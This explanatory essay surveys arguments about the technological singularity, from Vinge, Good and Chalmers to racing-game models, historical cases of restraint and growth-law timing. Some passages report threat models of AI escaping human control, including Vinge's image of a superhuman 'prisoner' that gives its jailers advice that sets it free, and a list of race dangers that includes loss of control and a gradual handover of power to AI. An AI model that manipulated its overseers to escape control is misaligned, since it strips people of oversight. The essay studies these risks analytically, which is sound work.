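# Whether human choices can steer a technological singularity, and how likely a transhuman collective is

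## What the singularity, steering and a transhuman collective mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive technological progress, so that earlier models of society stop working. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium that March. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. In the abstract, he asks whether such progress is avoidable and, if not, whether people can guide events so that they survive.

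Both questions contain other questions. A person might think that a singularity is certain but its date is not, or that the date is more or less fixed but who will win is undecided. The terms need defining before anyone can say how much human choice matters.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word was in use before Vinge adopted it. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology and changing ways of life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam paraphrased the idea in one sentence, without giving a date or mechanism or mentioning minds greater than human. Vinge took von Neumann to be thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge himself considered superhuman minds essential to the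 singularity, because without them, he thought, people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb.

The mechanism came from people who worked on computing. Alan Turing argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good then described a feedback loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that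 it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so before 2000.

The philosopher David Chalmers later put Good's reasoning into steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it beats the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it stands as far above that human as that human stands above a mouse. His argument runs:

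1. There will be AI (within centuries).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ (within decades).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (within decades).

Each step is qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, and Chalmers listed disasters, disinclination and active prevention. The argument therefore leaves room for people to decide against creating such systems. It also assumes that intelligence can be compared across systems. Chalmers granted this for simplicity, but a critic could reject it.

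A speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers are programs that run on the newest machines. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers noted that infinitely many doublings are physically impossible, but he saw little reason to think human brains are anywhere near the physical limit.

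Whether this becomes a runaway process depends on returns, meaning how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviewed models from rough sketches to detailed theories of economic growth and found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. The dispute is then over whether returns do increase. Vinge himself (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, imagined a law under which they don't, because the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power grows exponentially, as e^(kt), its logarithm is kt, so software improves by the same amount each year instead of accelerating.

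Vinge said in a 2001 interview that he first used the word on a panel in 1982, and he used it in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes both the interview and the article under *Singularity*. He reasoned that once the creative impetus no longer comes from human beings, what follows is in some sense unknowable to them, and in *Omni* he compared it to the centre of a black hole. Other writers use the word more loosely. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who describes it as a period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. An Alignment Forum entry sorts these usages into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good).

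This looseness has annoyed people who wanted to test the claim. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued over it for two weeks on the Extropians email list. Vinge joined in and reduced his position to two points, that a few more years of progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that progress after that will be harder to understand than any before. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this amounted to saying big changes will come when superhumans do. He had a point, because Vinge's concept didn't include his strong opinions about how soon and how fast the changes would come.

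That makes the concept easier to use in a way, because one can accept it and still dispute every date. The concept covers neither a booming economy with no superhuman mind, however strange life becomes, nor a superhuman machine that sits in a laboratory and has no effect on what anyone else invents.

### Four routes and a range of dates

In 1993 Vinge named four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Developers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Only the first is artificial intelligence in the usual sense. Vinge called work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification,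 which means raising human ability with tools rather than building a separate mind.

Every route except biology depends on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates largely on the hardware trend. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. The evidence for that range was thin. At a 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest machines of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if this last group was right, the singularity might never come.

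Vinge (2010) nevertheless kept the range. In *The Technological Singularity*, he told a conference on applied AI that the singularity was still the most likely non-catastrophic outcome and still on the same schedule. A little over four years of the range remain. Good's date passed without an ultraintelligent machine, and Chalmers noted another early prediction, of a singularity by 2021, which its author had withdrawn long before that year.

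Vinge's list of routes to the singularity changed more than his dates did. By 2010 he had added "Digital Gaia", in which a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors becomes intelligent as a whole. He had ranked a similar route first in 1998, when he guessed that the most likely course was a very abrupt transition through finely distributed systems, though he called the guess foolish. He ranked no singularity second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", a gentle merging of humanity and its networks named after Gregory Stock's 1993 book. Both of these routes include people, and he ranked them below no singularity.

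He also came to treat the number of routes as evidence in itself, because with so many projects that might lead there, the failure of any one matters less. This reasoning holds only if the routes can fail independently, but a general inability to write good software would block several at once.

### What steering could change

Steering means changing the transition by deliberate human choice. Five separate things are open to change, or may be:

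- Whether the transition happens at all.
- When it happens. A delay of ten years leaves the event in place but gives people ten more years to prepare.
- By which route it comes.
- Who or what holds power afterwards. The same technology could leave one company in charge, or many states, or machines that answer to nobody.
- Whether the result lasts, or gives way to something else within a few years.

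An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others, and Vinge is the clearest example. He held that people cannot choose whether the transition happens, because competition makes it unavoidable if it is possible at all. Yet in the same essay he compared humanity to someone who sets off an avalanche and is free to establish the initial conditions. In 2005 he called bans on research futile, then recommended intelligence amplification as a way to a "soft takeoff", a transition spread over years, instead of a "hard" one that might be over in less than 100 hours. These views are consistent, because people who cannot prevent the transition may still affect which route it takes.

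In his 2010 talk, Vinge said that amplifying people and joining networks with humanity both give some hope that "something like humanity" can guide further progress. He did not think this made either route safe. In his view, people carry millions of years of evolved aggression, and abruptly amplifying a few of them could be as dangerous as building a machine from scratch.

Claims about steering are easier to compare with a number attached. Let O be an outcome and let A and B be two courses of action open to somebody. The steerability of O with respect to that choice is the difference between two probabilities:

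steerability = | P(O if A) − P(O if B) |

If an outcome has a 30% chance under one policy and a 20% chance under another, its steerability with respect to that choice is 10 percentage points. Suppose the outcome is a singularity reached through intelligence amplification, and the chance of a singularity by any route is 80% under both policies. The choice then changes the chance of that route by 10 points without changing the chance of a singularity, which is a simple illustration of Vinge's position.

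The measure applies to a particular choice by a particular chooser. A government can choose among policies that no single researcher could carry out, so an outcome may be steerable for the government but nearly fixed for the researcher. The probabilities must also describe what would happen if someone took the action. Comparing countries that have adopted a policy with countries that have not would not show this, because the countries may differ in other ways.

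Vinge added to his avalanche comparison that it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. Suppose a minister is sure that a policy shifts the chance of disaster by 10 points, but thinks it equally likely to raise the chance as to lower it. Averaging over the two cases, she must give disaster the same probability with the policy as without it. Her estimate of steerability is then zero, even though she is sure the policy matters. An estimate near zero can therefore mean either that the choice has no effect or that nobody knows which way the effect runs, and better research could change the estimate only in the second case.

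### What counts as a transhuman collective

People might want to steer the singularity towards or away from a collective mind that includes human beings. The term "transhuman collective" has no settled definition, and the probability of such a collective depends heavily on which definition is used.

In the exchange among Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan argued that the singularity has already happened if it only requires organisations that can do what no member could do or even understand. He observed that firms build Boeing 747s although no one person fully understands them, and that language, money, writing and law let people combine into such large, flexible organisations. He thought direct neural links would transform the lives of individuals, but above that level would mostly make the existing process more efficient. Vinge recalled a man in the audience at a 1982 AI conference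 who dated the singularity to some centuries ago. On such a definition, the probability of a superhuman collective is 100% because one already exists.

A more useful definition of a transhuman collective is a group that includes humans whom technology has enhanced, linked or emulated, and that thinks or acts as one system, at a level beyond unaided human ability. Three forms meet this definition, and they differ in what joins their members.

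In a network collective, people and machines communicate by ordinary means such as speech, text and screens, and nobody's brain is altered. Vinge's early examples were office software that would make a team into a "combination organism" and the Usenet discussion groups that system administrators already relied on for help. This is the loosest form of collective, and a company with good software differs from it only by degree.

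In a linked-brain collective, members' brains exchange signals directly, through implants or some other interface. Vinge expected superhuman minds to communicate at rates far above those of speech or writing, and he wondered whether bandwidth might one day be used to distinguish self from other. By that test, the members of a network collective are still separate people, because the links between them have much less bandwidth than the links inside each brain. The links in a linked-brain collective might have enough bandwidth that its members would no longer count as separate.

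An emulation collective consists of human minds running as software. It requires whole brain emulation, a software copy of a particular brain detailed enough to think and behave as the original would. Vinge granted that this route avoids most people's reasons for thinking machine minds impossible. But he thought its most conservative form would yield only "weak superhumanity", the same mind running faster. A thousand fast copies of one engineer would get a great deal of engineering done, but none of them would have a thought that was beyond her.

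None of these is a collective of machines alone. Vinge distinguished the two kinds in a 2008 list of scenarios, summarised by Gizmodo. In his "Internet scenario", humanity and its networks together amount to a superhuman being, while in the Digital Gaia scenario the embedded processors do so by themselves. In practice, one could turn into the other. Vinge pointed out in 2010 that the human side of any network is limited to a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow. As a rough test, if the system would be just as capable without the people, they are no longer part of the mind but only its users.

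A transhuman collective is also different from a single ruling power, meaning one agent or body with the final say over the whole world. The word "collective" describes what a mind is made of, not how much it controls. A forecast that power will concentrate in one place therefore doesn't imply that a shared mind will form, since an unenhanced dictator or a single machine could rule everything. Many collectives could also exist and compete without any of them being in charge.

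## Whether competition makes the transition unavoidable

Anyone who hopes to steer the singularity, towards a human collective or towards anything else, first has to deal with Vinge's claim that people have no choice about whether it comes. His 1993 argument takes up a single paragraph. In steps, it runs:

1. Greater-than-human intelligence is technically possible.
2. Every advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage to whoever has it.
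3. The advantage is so compelling that somebody will always make the next advance, whatever laws or customs other people adopt.
4. A ban therefore changes only who gets there first.
5. So if the singularity can happen, it will.

Vinge left the first premise open and described what people would see if it were false. Computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. People would own very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". He thought people would remember the period as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

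The argument depends most on the third premise. Vinge held that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and deeply feared it. This is a much stronger claim than that one country's ban would fail. If every government wants the work stopped, the "someone else" who continues it must be either a group that can hide from all of them or a government that breaks its word. Vinge didn't say which he meant.

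The second premise has a gap at the last step. Past advances in automation helped their owners because the owners controlled them, and Vinge did not expect anyone to control a superhuman machine. He thought a prisoner who could think a million times faster than its jailers would eventually give them advice that also set it free. He also thought that any built-in rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the unrestricted machine. But if he was right, the winner of the race doesn't get an advantage, or doesn't keep it for long. The argument can still hold, because people race for what they expect to gain, but only if they are wrong about the danger or willing to accept it, and evidence might change their minds.

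Vinge's conclusion is only about whether the transition happens, so people can still set its initial conditions, as in his avalanche comparison. All his proposals for doing this were additional projects, such as chess tournaments open to human-computer teams, and he made clear that he wasn't asking for less AI research. This fits his premises, because if holding back only lets someone else get there first, people can influence the transition only by working harder on the route they prefer.

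### Three grounds for calling a technology inevitable

Vinge's claim is an example of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes this strong form from a weaker one, in which society also influences technology but technical momentum has more influence. Neither form explains where the momentum comes from. Writers on the singularity have offered at least three explanations, and different evidence would count against each.

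Vinge's own explanation is selection between rivals. In one version, called military–economic adaptationism, a society is free to refuse a useful technology, but it then loses wars or markets to societies that accept it, so it must copy them or fail. This can happen even if nobody wants it. Two historians could therefore both be right if one sees free choices throughout the history of a single laboratory and the other sees none in five centuries of warfare.

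Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption. This supports the mechanism but also implies that the pressure varies, because leaders have less reason to hurry when their rivals threaten them less. Selection by competition would look doubtful as a general law if several rivals had all known how to build a very advantageous technology but left it alone for generations.

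Ray Kurzweil argues that technological progress drives itself. Under his law of accelerating returns, evolution uses the products of each stage to create the next, first in biology and then in technology, so the pace of change grows exponentially. When one way of building computers reaches its limits, another replaces it. Relays gave way to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits, and in Kurzweil's charts the growth continues through wars and depressions.

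Followers of effective accelerationism, an online movement, go further and argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as capable as people across all intellectual work, is inevitable because of the second law of thermodynamics. The journalist Garrison Lovely describes the movement in his newsletter Obsolete.

A trend in what people have done does not force them to continue it. Computing power grew because companies kept paying for new factories. If it leveled off while demand stayed high, as in Vinge's world without a singularity, Kurzweil's law would be false. If it instead rose and fell with spending, the trend might still be useful for forecasting, but it would not sustain itself.

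The third explanation is that inventions form a fixed tree. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, defend this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that each invention depends on earlier ones, so people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they decide. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from running down into a valley.

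Barnett and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. The first is that inventors often come up with the same thing at about the same time. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, an ocean apart, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day in 1876. The second is that isolated societies develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed apart from his for more than 10,000 years, yet it too had street grids, irrigation, tax officials and a standing army. For AI, Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power for a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

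Simultaneous discoveries are good evidence that no single inventor matters much. Bell's choice to build a telephone made almost no difference to whether one was built, because Gray was close to building one too. But both men wanted a telephone. Their case can't show what would have happened if everyone able to build one had agreed not to, because nobody tried to reach such an agreement.

The Aztec comparison is better evidence, since the two cultures had no shared plans, but it fits less neatly than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Mesoamerican craftsmen made small wheeled figures, so they understood the wheel, but nobody there built carts because they had no draught animals to pull them. A society can therefore go centuries without adopting a technology it could build. Such long gaps count against a strict version of the tree, as would two societies that made the same inventions in a different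 order. The tree determines what people could invent next, but people also need a reason to want it. For Barnett and colleagues that reason is economic incentive, so their explanation based on the tree depends on their first one.

The AI researcher Kulveit disputes the essay on this point in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He says humanity coordinates badly today, but the way agency works at large scales can change, and a civilisation that acted with intent could find its way through the tree. Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, also rejects total determinism in *Technocalvinism*, arguing that people can at least choose which technologies to advance sooner. Kulveit raises a possibility that the essay leaves out, but he doesn't estimate how likely coordination is to improve before the transition arrives.

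### The same race as two different games

Selection pushes everyone forward only if racing pays better than holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, examine this with a two-player game. Two powers, A and B, each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back. In the version that supporters of racing have in mind, the payoffs look like this, with A's number first:

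| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Vinge's argument with two players. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each does better by breaking it.

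Now change two of the outcomes. Winning alone is worth 2 instead of 4, and racing together is worth 1 instead of 2:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A should still race if B races, but A now does best by holding back if B holds back. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will hold back if it is sure enough that the other will. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B holds back. Holding back is worth 3p to A, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A therefore does better by holding back when 3p is greater than 1 + p, which is when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation would require p to be above 2, which is impossible for a probability.

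Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons for changing the numbers in this direction. They think racing together is worse than its supporters admit, because haste adds to several dangers at once: machines escaping control, misuse by whoever controls them, preventive war, a cascade of smaller disruptions, and a gradual handover of power to AI. A technical solution that makes an AI do what its designers intend would remove only the first danger. The others need laws and treaties, which take time. Haste would also weaken safety research, because much of it consists of tests for danger, which are of little use to a developer who can't stop without falling behind.

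They also doubt that the winner would get what it wants. The case for racing depends on AGI giving its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else. That advantage may require a long lead, which may be hard to keep when rivals can steal the model or sabotage the data centre. An intelligence explosion might lengthen the lead, but it would also make it more likely that no human controls the result.

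For these reasons they lower the value of racing together from 2 to 1 and the value of winning alone from 4 to 3, and conclude that racing no longer dominates. Their numbers don't quite support this. If winning alone is worth 3, racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, which is more than the 3p from holding back whenever p is below 1. A would therefore still race if it had any doubt about B. The argument works only if winning alone is worth less than 3, as in the second table. Their worries about losing control support a lower value, because a lone racer also runs that risk.

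In a footnote they change the payoffs more drastically, to reflect that extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. If racing together is worth −1 in the second table, A does best by holding back whatever B does, and competition no longer gives anyone a reason to race. People who agree about the logic of the game can therefore disagree completely about what to do, depending on how they weigh the danger of AGI against the danger of losing to a rival.

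Governments could also try to change the game. Verification, or checking whether a rival is keeping an agreement, raises p, and enforcement lowers the payoff from cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a sanction that cut a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2 would make holding back the better choice whenever p was above two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that few concrete proposals for such enforcement exist.

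They also point out that A's behaviour affects the other side's p. A country that races because it expects its rival to race gives the rival a reason to race too. In 2025 they did not think an AGI race was under way, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. That judgement could quickly become outdated.

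### How a race affects safety

In these games a player either races or doesn't. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, ask instead how careful the racers will be. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
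- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so precautions cost speed.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and any disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, a team gains little by cutting precautions.

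Suppose n teams are racing and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The team stops cutting when se/µ equals 1/n, so its safety level is s = µ/(en), or full safety if µ is at least en. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous, while a larger µ makes it safer.

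Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Strong teams can take precautions and still have a good chance of winning, but weak teams take more risks to compete. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, so the danger comes from races in which every team is weak.

When every team knows every capability, the danger comes from close races. If the leader is ahead of the second team by ∆ and the enmity between teams is e, the leader can keep its safety level no higher than ∆/e. Above that level, the second team would do better to drop its own precautions and overtake. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.25, the leader's safety level is 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. Knowing a rival's progress can therefore raise the risk, because a team that sees another just behind it cuts precautions it might otherwise have kept.

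Putting numbers into the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. In the last row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters little, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Extra teams usually increase the risk, but not always. When enmity is 0.5, µ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to a little over 1%, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

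Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the no-information case, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Developers who publish test scores for each new model move the field towards the public-information case. Secrecy could counter this, but it also makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements. The paper's other suggestions are to merge teams, reduce enmity and favour approaches in which recklessness adds little speed.

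All of these would change the initial conditions, so the model gives Vinge's qualification some support. It can't support his claim of inevitability, because its teams have no option to stay out, so somebody always builds the AI. The model also assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. If nobody knows how to do that, the 0% in the first row is far too low.

### Whether expecting a singularity brings it closer

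Racers act on their own estimates of the payoffs, so a widespread belief that AGI is inevitable may help bring it about. Lovely's post quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told the New York Times in 2019, "Technology happens because it is possible." Lovely answers that technology comes from deliberate human choices under powerful pressures, which people have changed before. The essay Keep the Future Human goes further and proposes hard global limits that would keep AI's general ability at about human level.

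Vinge could accept that people choose freely and still argue that competition makes the transition unavoidable, since the players in a prisoner's dilemma choose freely and both still race. His opponents need to show that enough people can coordinate their choices, and a global limit is at least a proposal for doing so.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that talk of inevitability narrows the range of policies people are willing to consider. They compare manifestos by a group that fears extinction, an investor who wants to accelerate AI development and an institute that studies present harms. They also cite Bareis and Katzenbach's earlier finding that official AI documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. Texts like these can show how people argue, but not that a government would have acted differently if it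 had read something else.

Jedlička thinks the expectation of a technological singularity could also work against it. By "social singularity" he means a break in society caused by people anticipating a technological singularity, before any such machine exists. If enough people expect and dread the machine, they may organise to redirect or stop the work, and the prediction would defeat itself. He compares the opposite case, a prediction that fulfils itself, to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its depositors believe it will. He also borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door, which people then decide whether to walk through.

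This is a gap in Vinge's argument, which considers frightened governments but not a public that forces them to act. Jedlička doesn't say how likely such a break is, and two of his own points are reasons to doubt that it would slow the race. One is that the Luddites, who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, had mostly short-lived effects. The other is that he expects the United States, China and Europe to respond to AI differently because their institutions differ. A revolt that stopped work in only one of them would be like a ban that doesn't cover the others, and Vinge's argument is strongest in that case.

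### Three cases of restraint

Barnett and colleagues argue that people may delay or regulate a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, but can't forgo it. Catholic monarchies licensed printing presses, and Protestantism grew anyway. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s and gave up within five years. Barnett and colleagues don't count the decline of nuclear power in America as restraint, because coal and gas do the same job. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them. Yet nine states have them today, far fewer than could build them, so rivalry doesn't always rule out restraint. But such partial restraint would not prevent a singularity, because a single builder could cause one.

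Molecular biologists gave up the least. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The group worried, for example, about bacteria with new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. At the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them before the end of the decade.

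The moratorium had lasted about seven months. The technology was very attractive, and by 1978 researchers working with Genentech had made human insulin in bacteria. Checking compliance was fairly easy because few laboratories had the skills and most of them depended on grants that a funder could withdraw, though private companies followed the rules only voluntarily. Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can agree on a short delay and on conditions for going ahead, but it isn't evidence that they can give up a technology, since they never meant to.

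Restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. After Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people. The UN General Assembly called for a ban in a nonbinding declaration in 2005. The United States has no federal ban. Almost thirty years after the Dolly announcement, nobody has produced a verified human clone.

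But the temptation to clone people was weak. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and a cloned child would take as long to grow up as any other. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence. That is a fair answer, but it narrows their claim, since people's choices have then settled the matter for at least a generation. Enforcement was patchy, and a secret clone is possible, though a scientist who wanted credit would have to come forward. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had broken a closely related norm almost alone, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

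The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, went further by requiring its members to give up a whole class of weapons. The United States had already renounced them in 1969. Their military value was doubtful, because germs act slowly and are hard to aim, and the main powers had nuclear weapons to deter each other. The treaty provided no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

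In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 described the country's biological weapons programme to British intelligence, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. The Soviet Union had never restrained its programme, but the United States has held back from offensive biological weapons since 1969, as far as anyone outside its government can tell.

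Vinge's third premise held in this case, since somebody else did go ahead, but the case counts against his second. The United States held back for almost two decades while its rival raced, yet it didn't end up with the zero in the tables above. The Soviet weapons were secret, so they couldn't frighten anybody, and the Soviet Union collapsed without using them.

Advanced AI is more tempting than any of these. It can earn money at every step, so developers benefit sooner than they would from a weapon kept for war or a cloned child who has yet to grow up. No single event would show that a line had been crossed, as the birth of a clone would. AI is easier to police than germs in one respect, because training the most capable models takes large data centres that are hard to hide, while a government can grow germs in an ordinary-looking laboratory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect this to change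 as chips and algorithms improve and developers learn to spread training over many sites. An agreement that relies on watching data centres would then need another way to check compliance.

None of the three cases involved rival governments that believed the first to succeed would dominate the rest. The atomic bomb comes closer, but rivalry doesn't fully explain its development. American scientists began work on it partly because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project, but it continued.

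## How much time there is, and what slowing down achieves

People who can't stop a race may still be able to slow it. The value of a delay depends on whether progress speeds up, and by how much. A few extra months mean little if progress is steady and decades remain, but a lot if most of the change comes in the final year.

### A growth law and its deadline

One equation covers the main possibilities. Let A be the capability of the best AI systems, on a scale where it makes sense to speak of doubling, and let t be time in years. Then

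dA/dt = kA^(1+b)

where k sets the overall speed and b the strength of the feedback from capability to further growth. If b is 0, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, so every doubling takes equally long, as with compound interest. If b is above 0, a system twice as capable improves more than twice as fast, and doubling times shrink. If b is below 0, it improves less than twice as fast, and doubling times lengthen. Each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before.

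Small differences in b matter a great deal. If the first doubling takes two years, the rest go like this:

| b | First three doublings (years) | Ten doublings, or about 1,000-fold growth | Capability becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2, 2.8, 4 | 150 years | never |
| 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | never |
| 0.1 | 2, 1.9, 1.7 | 15 years | 30 years |
| 0.5 | 2, 1.4, 1 | 6.6 years | 6.8 years |
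| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5 | just under 4 years | 4 years |

With b = 1, the doubling times match those in Chalmers's speed explosion and add up to four years. Starting from A = 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/4). Capability reaches 2 after two years, 4 after three years and 8 after three and a half years, half a year before the solution diverges.

Suppose a legislature needs a year to pass a law. If it begins immediately, it finishes with three years to spare, when capability has grown by a third. If it waits until capability has quadrupled, it finishes just as the four years end. If it waits until capability has doubled again, it finishes six months too late.

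A year is optimistic. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models were not due to begin until August 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

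An explosion is also hard to recognize early. Capability doubles in the first two years whatever b is, so someone who has seen only one doubling can't tell steady growth from a four-year explosion. By the time the difference is obvious, most of the time to act is gone.

There are two ways to slow growth under this law. A six-week pause adds six weeks whenever it happens, which is only 3% of the full four years but almost a quarter of the last six months. A restriction that halves k, perhaps by limiting chips, doubles whatever time is left. With b = 1, it adds four years if imposed at the start but only six months if imposed after three doublings.

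### What would bend the curve

No real capability becomes infinite, and several limits would take effect long before the physical ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how this could happen. In its models, what grows is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power developers need to train an AI model of a given ability. Human researchers and AI models find improvements together, and these lead to more capable AI models, which help find the next improvements.

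They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the strength of that loop, and adding the loops gives a total that corresponds to 1 + b. As an invented example, suppose a 1% rise in efficiency directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.5%. It also raises the capability of models by 2%, and each 1% rise in capability raises the rate of discovery by another 0.3%. The total is 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1, so b is 0.1. If models were slightly less useful in research, so that the 0.3 fell to 0.2, the total would be 0.9, and progress would fade unless people kept adding staff and chips.

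A shortage of chips for experiments could weaken the link in this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. An AI that had a thousand good ideas a day would still have to wait for chips to test them.

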